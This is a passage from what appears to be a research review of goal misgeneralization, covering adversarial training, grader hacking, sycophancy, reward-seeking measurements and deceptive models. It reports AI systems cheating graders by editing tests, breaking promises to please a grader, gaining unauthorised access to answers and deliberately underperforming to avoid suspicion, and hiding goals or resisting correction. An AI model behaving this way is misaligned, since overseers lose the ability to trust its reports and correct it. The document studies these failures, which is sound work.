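In another respect, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural proxies. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, and success rates averaged only 22.2% on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A model with a natural proxy would not have had such training, so it might reveal the proxy readily unless it could hide it and had a reason to.

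Wang and colleagues show that the method used to plant a behaviour in a model can distort an experiment's results. They examined 80 models from an earlier set, which had learned secret rules for deciding whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. Retraining with a gentler method repaired much of the damage. One tool for looking inside the models became better at revealing the rule in those whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most.

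However, more realistic models are not always easier to audit. The activations of medical models with a racial bias revealed more about that bias when the models had better medical knowledge, but the activations of those with a gender bias revealed less when the models were better at conversation. Auditors therefore cannot predict their success rate on natural behaviours by simply adjusting their rate on planted ones up or down.

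### Proxies without a familiar name

Each of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* can be described in one line of English, and the investigator succeeds by writing a similar description. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether an auditor would recognise a proxy that people have no word for. Such proxies may exist, since people could not see or name the differences that Cardozo and colleagues' classifier found in heatmaps.

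SHIFT has an advantage here because a judge can remove a feature without being able to name it. It is enough for the judge to see that the feature is strongest in passages that clearly have nothing to do with a person's profession. Proxies that look relevant are harder to handle. If someone had used a similar method on Alice's assistant before the pandemic, the features for restaurants, friends and dinner times would all have seemed relevant to arranging her social life, and removing them would have made the assistant worse. The assistant treats a restaurant as the goal when it should be only one way of meeting friends. A list of features does not show this difference, so a judge would also need to know how the assistant uses each feature to make decisions.

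Developers could instead look for the core feature, which they can name without thinking of any proxy. In CoinRun, this would mean checking whether the agent's internal representation includes the coin. Trinh and colleagues' agent would have failed that check before anyone moved a coin, provided the check could distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The check can reveal some wrong goals, but an agent that passed might still represent the coin without pursuing it. The check would be much harder for an assistant, because "what Alice prefers" has no single appearance to search for.

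## Experiments on repeated correction

Developers may not need to foresee every proxy if they can correct a model often enough. They find a failure, retrain the model on it and look for another, and the failures may become rarer and milder until few remain. Developers already do something like this when they train large models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes screening and auditing for cheating throughout training. If repeated correction works, a proxy nobody thought of will eventually cause a failure, from which developers will learn what to correct.

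### When developers can stop

The best theoretical support comes from Alavi's linear model of independent cues. If the core feature is intact, the classifier gets every group of images right exactly when

$$s_{\text{core}}>\sum_{j\in U}s_j,$$

where $s$ is the strength of a cue and $U$ is the set of untreated shortcuts. Developers can therefore stop once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

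Suppose the bird has strength 2.0, the background 1.5, a watermark 1.2 and a colour tint 0.6. The three shortcuts add up to 3.3, so the classifier fails when all of them mislead. If developers treat the background, the other two add up to 1.8, and the bird outweighs them even when both mislead, whether or not anyone has noticed the tint. If developers treat the watermark instead, the remaining shortcuts add up to 2.1, which is slightly more than the bird's strength.

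In this model, removing the strongest shortcut first is the quickest way to reach the stopping point, and a simple search finds that order. In each round, the search randomises one cue at a time, measures how far the classifier's score moves on average, and treats the cue that moves it most. Randomising a shortcut of strength $s$ reverses it half the time, and each reversal moves the score by $2s$, so the average movement is $s$, which is largest for the strongest shortcut.

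In Alavi's simulations, the search recovered the order of strength in 94% to 98% of cases. With a real network, on the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts, it found all four in every run, in roughly the right order. Worst-group accuracy reached 71.3%, about the same as when Alavi treated all four directly.

Knowing when to stop the search is harder. One rule that takes little computation is to stop when no single edit changes any of the classifier's answers, but this can miss shortcuts that mislead the classifier only in combination. Suppose the core feature has strength 1.0, two shortcuts have strength 0.8 each, and all three agree with the label in every training picture. The score for the correct answer is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers it to 1.0, so the answer stays the same and the search stops. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the classifier gets the answer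 wrong.

This is why the test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs on the pictures with eight added shortcuts. In those three runs, a developer who relied on it would have stopped before correcting anything. The test based on the network's margin found all eight shortcuts, and retraining then brought worst-group accuracy to 71.2%.

Even the better test covers only the cues that a person or program has proposed editing. Alavi also derives an upper limit on a finished model's error, but it applies only to the listed kinds of edit, made one at a time. On the bird photographs, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%. The stopping condition is also hard to check, because developers would need to know the combined strength of the shortcuts they have not found.

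### People as attackers

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports the longest of these experiments, which tested language inference. Crowd workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. They saw the model's answers as they wrote, and earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model but not other people. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on everything they had collected. They ran 20 rounds of 550 statements each, then repeated the process with a model they never retrained and with no model.

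The workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, but they fooled the unchanged model about as often as before. Wallace and colleagues then tested the results on 979 statements that experts had written without testing them against a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against its own updated versions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. In earlier work, training on a single round of attacks had improved accuracy only on other attacks, so the number of rounds probably matters.

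Some shortcuts weakened even though nobody had told the workers about them. For example, the wording of a statement often reveals its label to a reader who has not seen the paragraph. A classifier that saw only the statements guessed 75.4% of labels correctly in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the data from attacks on the retrained model. Always guessing the more common label would have scored only about 55%, so much of the shortcut remained.

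The gains also levelled off. The model's best accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, although it had trained on roughly 700 examples for each paragraph. The 20 rounds of attacks helped the model with new statements about the same ten paragraphs, but gave no advantage on two standard tests with other texts, one of them designed to expose shortcuts.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that would almost never fail to block a sentence that added an injury to a story. For the first round of attacks, contractors wrote sentences that added an injury but that the classifier accepted. For the next, a language model paraphrased those sentences. For the last, contractors used a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each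 round.

After the retraining, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. A researcher who did not know which classifier each failure came from judged the later ones to be milder. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. On ordinary stories, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences.

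The doubling in search time shows that the kinds of failure contractors look for have become rarer, but it provides little evidence about other kinds. Ziegler and colleagues also think that many failures occurred because the model was fairly small and had limited ability. A classifier that fails to detect an implied injury for this reason has made a mistake without pursuing a wrong goal.

### Models as attackers

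Newer studies use models as attackers, which makes extra rounds easier to run. In *RvB* (2026), a red team attacks the filter that guards a language model and a blue team repairs it. The filter stopped none of the attacks at first and still only 45% of new ones by the last round. Later versions also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the repairs did not undo one another.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) repaired the programs that grade AI agents on coding tasks. One model tries to pass the grader without doing the task, and another patches the grader. The patch stays only if an honest solution still passes. This corrects the specification rather than the agent, but it follows the same cycle of attack and repair.

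On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, the loop used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the patched grader.

| Grader | Success of attacks based on published exploits | Success of attacks without hints | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After 2 iterations | 17% | 2% | 98% |
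| After 5 iterations | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| After 8 iterations | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| After 13 iterations | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final result is excellent, but progress was uneven, and the last column of the table depends on an extra repair. Some patches blocked honest solutions along with the cheating. The final grader at first stopped nearly all the attacks but also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then had a model relax those patches, and the table shows the relaxed versions. The jump at iteration 5 appears only after this change.

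Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, whose tasks vary more. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and the share of honest solutions that the graders accepted fell from 76% to 65%.

The loop stops when its attacker finds no more exploits, which can happen too soon. In one version on KernelBench, the attacker could not read the grader's code and the tasks did not share patches. The loop stopped after two iterations, but 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still worked. An attacker that could read the code found subtler exploits, such as slowing down the reference program so that its own program looked 93,862 times faster. Attackers without access to the code did not find this exploit in any of 49 attempts.

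An attacker that learns from its own successes may keep repeating them. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a model to write attacks on another model and rewarded it only for success. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks with the same aim, divided by its value before training. After 12 iterations, variety had fallen to 0.891 when Tava also kept retraining the target, and to 0.496 when the target never changed. Retraining the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Tava ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

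*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three earlier runs of the same kind. The attacker's median success rate rose from about 4% over the first three updates to 40% over the last three, even though each run included 12 updates to the target. The variety of the attacks also fell by more than a quarter. Repeated correction therefore did not keep up with the attacker, and it covered fewer kinds of weakness as the runs went on. A proxy that the attacker's favourite patterns do not test could survive any number of such rounds.

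### The nearest unblocked strategy

A correction may also replace one failure with a similar one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. His entry of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that maximises human happiness and finds that heroin would produce a lot of it. When the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin, the AI switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each fix seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find another option.

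In symbols, the AI maximises $U_i$ and chooses an option $X_i$ that the programmers dislike. They subtract a penalty $P_i$:

$$U_{i+1}=U_i-P_i.$$

Whatever made $X_i$ attractive is still in $U_{i+1}$, so the new best option is likely to be a close variant of $X_i$ that avoids the penalty.

Arbital lists three preconditions: the AI searches for whatever serves its goal, there are too many similar options for the programmers to list, and the programmers have no exact definition of what they value. By contrast, a ban on the centre square would work in noughts and crosses, because the programmers could check every other square.

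*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of real regulations, such as those on drug patents and airline tickets. The researchers rewarded a language model for scoring well under the rules and added a patch whenever it exploited a loophole. In five simulations that ran for 100 iterations, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches banned the visible form of a strategy but not the mechanism behind it, so later strategies used the same mechanism in more compliant language. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many known loopholes the model found.

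In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. The organisers changed the rules to weaken one of its tactics. Lenat, quoted in a comment on the blog post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, said the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole involved sinking damaged ships so that they would not slow the fleet.

Both are cases of specification gaming, and the problem may be less severe for goal misgeneralization. Liu and colleagues' model earned reward for each new loophole, so training pushed it to find more. When the reward is already correct, retraining on a case that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal means that pursuing the proxy no longer earns reward. A mouse that has learned to seek a corner earns nothing in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and seeking the corner in a slightly different way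 won't earn it more.

A narrower version of the proxy could still survive. After retraining during a pandemic, Alice's assistant might learn to book restaurants except in a pandemic, and still book them when she has a broken leg. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests letting the system work out what many patches have in common. For example, a cleaning robot that receives separate bans on breaking white, blue and red vases might learn not to break vases at all. But a commenter there points out that this works only if the intended rule is simpler than the unintended ones. The outcome therefore depends again on inductive bias. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits.

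Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of the argument. But in his comments on Arbital, he says sensible developers would not build a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to improvised penalties, because it looks hopeless from the start. Avoiding that design helps only if the systems they build instead do not learn to maximise such a goal.

Ziegler and colleagues' results give mild evidence that retraining their classifier created few new failures. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that retraining had not fixed. In image classifiers, however, correcting for one shortcut can make a model do worse where another shortcut misleads it, which is called the Whac-A-Mole effect.

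### Harm before correction

Learning from failures is possible only if the failures don't destroy everything worth saving. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the world after a mistake.

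At first the agent is so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Its experience fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". It then becomes skilled enough to cut down every tree, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. Because a tree still appears occasionally, the agent eventually learns to leave the last few alone. The forest recovers, and from then on the agent usually keeps six to nine trees standing.

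Correct feedback eventually fixed the agent's goal without anyone naming the proxy, but this depended on an empty forest slowly regrowing. When Shah and colleagues set that regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover.

The agent ran in 256 copies of the world at once, and most copies lost all their trees because the same policy controlled the agent in each. Developers who release one model to everyone at the same time take a similar risk. Shah and colleagues add that in a world with many powerful AI systems, a few failures could change conditions for the other systems and cause more failures.

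Even a small risk of permanent harm accumulates over repeated failures. If each failure has an independent 1% chance of causing permanent harm, and developers need 50 failures to find all the proxies, the chance of permanent harm at least once is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

One response is to let the failures happen where they do no harm. Contractors working for Ziegler and colleagues searched for injurious sentences that no reader would see, and regret-based training searches for bad situations inside a simulator. This is much safer than learning from accidents, but the testing has to continue as the system improves. Testing the tree-chopping agent while it was still clumsy would have revealed no problem, because it could not yet destroy a forest.

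### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model with a wrong goal sometimes reveals it. The deceptive model that Shah and colleagues imagine never reveals its goal in training, because it knows that misbehaving could get it shut down. Attackers searching for failures would find none, so retraining would have nothing to correct. Developers would see failures fall to zero and could not tell whether they had this model or the intended one.

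Retraining might even hide a problem. If attacks look different from ordinary use, a model can reduce its failures under attack by becoming more cautious only on inputs that look like attacks, without any intent to deceive. This could partly explain why Ziegler and colleagues' classifier became harder to attack but missed about as many injuries in ordinary stories as before. However, each version missed only two or three injuries, so the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

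Developers can make their tests more like ordinary use, or check random samples of real work. This should catch a model that is careful only under obvious attack, but would work less well against one that waits for a rare opportunity. Shah and colleagues imagine such a model, a coding assistant that starts stealing only when it is confident that nobody will notice.

Overseers could also use a deceptive model's own knowledge that they would object to its behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest using other models as evaluators, in addition to tools that look inside models. In debate, two models compete, and each is rewarded for credibly pointing out flaws in the other's actions. An evaluator that shares the original model's parameters may also have access to what that model knows about its own misbehaviour. However, the evaluator might have the same undesired goal, so the reward for exposing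 flaws would have to outweigh any incentive not to report them.

A system with a wrong goal might also resist correction. In Arbital's story, the programmers' last fix seems to work, and the AI then becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will. The story could end well if the AI kept checking new plans with people and let them change its goal. But an AI that reliably did this would already have much of what the corrections were meant to produce.

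### Conditions for convergence

Repeated correction should converge if failures are visible, survivable and informative. A failure is *visible* if developers are looking where it occurs and recognise it as a failure. It is *survivable* if they can still repair the damage and retrain the system. It is *informative* if retraining on it removes the proxy, not just one way of pursuing it.

A simple model shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose each round removes a share $r$ of the proxies that cause visible failures, and retraining introduces $c$ new ones on average. The number of such proxies then follows

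$$N_{t+1}=(1-r)N_t+c,$$

and settles at $c/r$. If a system starts with 20 proxies and each round removes 20% of them without adding any, about two remain after ten rounds. If each round also adds one, the number never falls below five, however long developers continue. Uninformative failures make $r$ small. Proxies that cause no visible failures are not counted in $N$, so the number can reach zero while they remain.

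CoinRun meets all three conditions once someone moves the coin. The agent's score shows that it missed the coin, the mistake harms nobody, and training on levels where the coin has moved teaches the agent to seek it.

Other tasks fail only because the grader cannot detect whether the agent followed the instructions. One Terminal Bench task requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Zhong and colleagues point out that the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment. No patch to that grader can catch an agent that skips the overwriting, so the only remedy is to redesign the environment.

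In Shah and colleagues' invented dialogue, Alice's assistant makes suggestions that no longer match her requests once a pandemic begins. This mismatch might seem to make its behavior easier to correct, but the assistant persuades her to go to the restaurant by lying about vaccines. If the developers judged the assistant by whether Alice accepted its suggestions, they would count this as a success.

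## Observations of large models in training and use

Developers' accounts of large language models provide more direct evidence of whether capable systems learn goals that no one listed in advance. Experiments with planted shortcuts or purpose-built tasks cannot show whether this happens in ordinary development. Researchers have also recently measured one unwanted tendency at several stages of a real training run.

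Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming in that the reward was correct. Published accounts of these cases often lack the detail to tell whether it was.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

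Three days is a quick response, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week.

Several checks had missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. No test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

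OpenAI had thought of this proxy, however. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that developers fail to imagine proxies, and more to the claim that imagining one does little good unless someone also tests for it.

The sycophancy probably came from the reward. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Alavi similarly found that treating one shortcut in an image classifier could remove accidental protection against another.

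Some of the lasting fixes, such as a test for sycophancy before each release, target a named trait, while others are more general. OpenAI said it would let testers' impressions block a release even when the measurements look good, and that it might let volunteers try some models early. These changes could catch faults nobody has listed, because a tester can notice that a model seems wrong without being able to name the problem.

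### A habit that nobody had listed

The other case is closer to an unforeseen proxy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until the habit grew again with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

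The investigators then noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

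A small difference in reward is enough to spread a habit. The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how the average level $\bar s$ of a trait changes under selection:

$$\Delta\bar s=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s].$$

Here $s$ is the level of the trait in one answer, and $w$ is the weight training gives that answer, scaled so that the average weight is 1. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait earn more reward than others, whatever the reason. The last term covers changes that do not come from selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models. In its simplest test, on a small artificial policy, traits became more common during training if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

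Suppose that 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training weights answers in proportion to their reward, the odds of a goblin mention rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. The share of answers with a goblin is 1.2% after one round, 5.9% after ten and 28% after twenty. Someone watching a single round would see little change. OpenAI likewise reports that no test score collapsed and no training measurement jumped.

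OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after first measuring the habit. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. A search of that model's training data found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

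The reward was wrong here too, since it gave extra points for mentioning creatures, which nobody had meant to encourage. But it applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This spread looks more like misgeneralization, because the model carried a habit into situations where training had not rewarded it. That interpretation is uncertain, because developers sometimes reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which would have taught the habit directly if it happened here.

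This case is better evidence than the other that training can instil something nobody thought to list, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that overuses a word is not pursuing a goal by doing so, and the habit does not become more dangerous as the model becomes more capable.

### Models that seek the grader's approval

More worryingly, a model might learn to pursue reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a program called a *grader* scores the model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. These are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

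Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They started with questions of style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the programming language Python with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. The method then has three steps:

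1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers measure the result as a difference in log-odds,

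$$\Delta_f=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ is how often the model shows feature $f$ when the grader is supposed to prefer it, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when the other party is. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Each of these design choices solves a practical problem. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer that would make them look good. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred what the other parties preferred. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law.

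Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Preferences between those other parties changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just follow any document more closely. The increase in siding with the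 grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

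| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

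It is hard to tell whether this was goal misgeneralization, because the rise during the run fits two explanations. If o3's graders sometimes rewarded cheating, training directly reinforced satisfying the grader over doing the task. If the graders were always right, a model that sought their approval would still have earned full reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training reward was clearly wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks, and they had learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

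The o3 result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a student project, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have had their intended effect on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

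Researchers described reward-seeking years before these measurements, but being able to name this proxy does little to help developers prevent it. Reweighting needs training examples in which the proxy and the label disagree. Here the label is the grader's verdict, so a model that predicts the verdict correctly always matches the label. Searching for levels with high regret has the same difficulty, because a model that always earns the highest possible reward has no regret on any level. A reward-seeking model would behave differently from a model with the intended goal only where the grader is absent or mistaken. Correcting the grader's mistakes would make the reward more accurate, but the model would still seek reward.

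### Variety can favour a general proxy

The blog post *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This hypothesis complicates the advice to make training more varied.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts and divide them equally among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment improves only when the model practises there, while a strategy that carries over perfectly improves with every attempt.

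| Number of environments | Attempts that improve each local trick | Attempts that improve a general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. Each kind of attempt has its own skill level, which improves faster the more often the system uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking can come to dominate because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

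The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average at the start and that it carries over at least as well as direct skill does. The post's author calls some of the model's other simplifications unrealistic and proposes experiments to test it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which could help test such arguments. One reader of the blog post objects that reward-seeking might depend on direct skill in every environment. Reasoning that a grader rewards working code does not give a model the skill to write it, so training might gain more by improving the model's programming. Another reader points out that arithmetic also carries over well and is unrelated to seeking reward.

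The point about arithmetic extends to goals. "Do what the user wants" is also a strategy that works in every environment, so varied training should favour it over local tricks. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places removes the advantage of running right, but "get the coin" and "get the points" still earn the same reward in every level. Varied training can therefore remove many proxies that nobody has named without separating the intended goal from an equally general proxy. If graders make mistakes, training favours seeking reward over the intended goal, because a model that seeks reward will exploit mistakes that an obedient model would leave alone. Developers who add environments faster than they can check the graders could make this worse.

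### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting*, a remedy from 2025, is for cases where developers know that training will reward behaviour they do not want. They add an instruction that asks for that behaviour during training, then remove the instruction before release. For example, if a model can pass some programming tasks by cheating, the instruction might tell it to pass the tests by any means.

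Inoculation prompting instructs a model to cheat during training so that cheating does not teach it to disobey. Without the instruction, a model that earns reward by cheating learns to act against its developers' wishes, and this lesson can spread to other situations. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, but they add that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

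Someone has to describe the trait to ask for it. The description can be broad: "get the highest score however you can" covers exploits that nobody has listed. But it covers only behaviour that the model would connect with the instruction. Nobody at OpenAI would have told a model to mention goblins before knowing that the reward favoured them.

The Nerdy personality provides a rough test of whether a broad description can keep a habit from spreading. Its training prompt included an instruction to use playful language, much as an inoculation prompt might, but did not mention creatures. The habit of mentioning creatures still spread to conversations without the prompt. OpenAI did not design the prompt as a remedy, and reused training data may explain some of the spread, so this is only weak evidence that the description needs to be specific.

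Inoculation prompting is even harder to apply when the reward is correct. Before the pandemic, Alice wants restaurant bookings and her assistant makes them. The assistant's developers see no bad behaviour being rewarded, so they have no reason to write an inoculating instruction.

### What pretraining contributes

The strongest reason to expect better results from large models is that they learn so much before reinforcement learning begins. The CoinRun agents started with no knowledge of coins, so any goal they learned had to come from what they observed in the game. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people making plans with friends. It has learned something about why people eat out together and why they might stop during a pandemic, so "arrange what Alice prefers" may be as easy for it to learn as "book a restaurant".

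Two theoretical accounts support the view that a model's starting point matters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) predicts a model's motivations from how strongly training selects for each one and how likely each was beforehand. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how the starting point affects what reinforcement learning produces, including a "rich-get-richer" effect in which an already common tendency gets more practice and grows stronger.

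How much the starting point helps depends on whether the reward is correct. Suppose a model trained with the weighting rule from the goblin example acts on the intended goal in 95% of its attempts and on a proxy in the other 5%. If both earn the same reward, these shares never change. If the proxy earns 2% more, its odds grow by a factor of 1.02 each round, and it overtakes the intended goal after about 149 rounds. Good pretraining could therefore protect against goal misgeneralization while the reward is correct, but could only delay the effect of a reward that is consistently wrong.

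Some of the evidence fits this hopeful view. The early o3 checkpoint was much less sensitive to its grader than the late one, and the unmodified Kimi K2.5 barely favoured the grader when choosing how to build lists. In the image tests by Li and colleagues and by Alavi, larger models coped better with misleading cues. But they still used the shortcuts, and how models use cues to label pictures may be a poor guide to what goals they learn.

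Knowledge also makes some proxies easier to learn. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model would benefit from representing its user, developer and grader, and that these representations should become clearer as the model improves. A CoinRun agent could hardly have learned to seek a grader's approval, because it lacked the concept of a grader that a large language model has. Pretraining may therefore make crude proxies, such as always booking a restaurant, less likely while making it possible to learn more sophisticated ones.

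A model can represent its developers' wishes accurately and still act on something else. After reading the invented documents, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leadership would regard a broken promise as a serious failure, and then broke the promise because it expected the grader to run tests. Højmark and colleagues selected this example for its clarity.

### Evidence without a control group

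A developer's report starts from a failure that someone noticed, so it doesn't count the traits that nobody noticed or the training changes that did no harm. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one of the five failed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Even that range assumes that the other four had no hidden faults.

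The failures people notice are also unlikely to be typical. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", and hundreds of millions of people can recognise flattery. A subtler goal might leave no such trace, and a model might conceal it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

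A single case can still provide good evidence about causes when investigators make comparisons within it. OpenAI compared outputs with and without creatures on the same tasks, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after it retired the Nerdy personality. The explanation for GPT-5.5 is less certain. That model mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many of the creature words in its training data. Confirming that this data was responsible would require training the model again without it, which would be very expensive.

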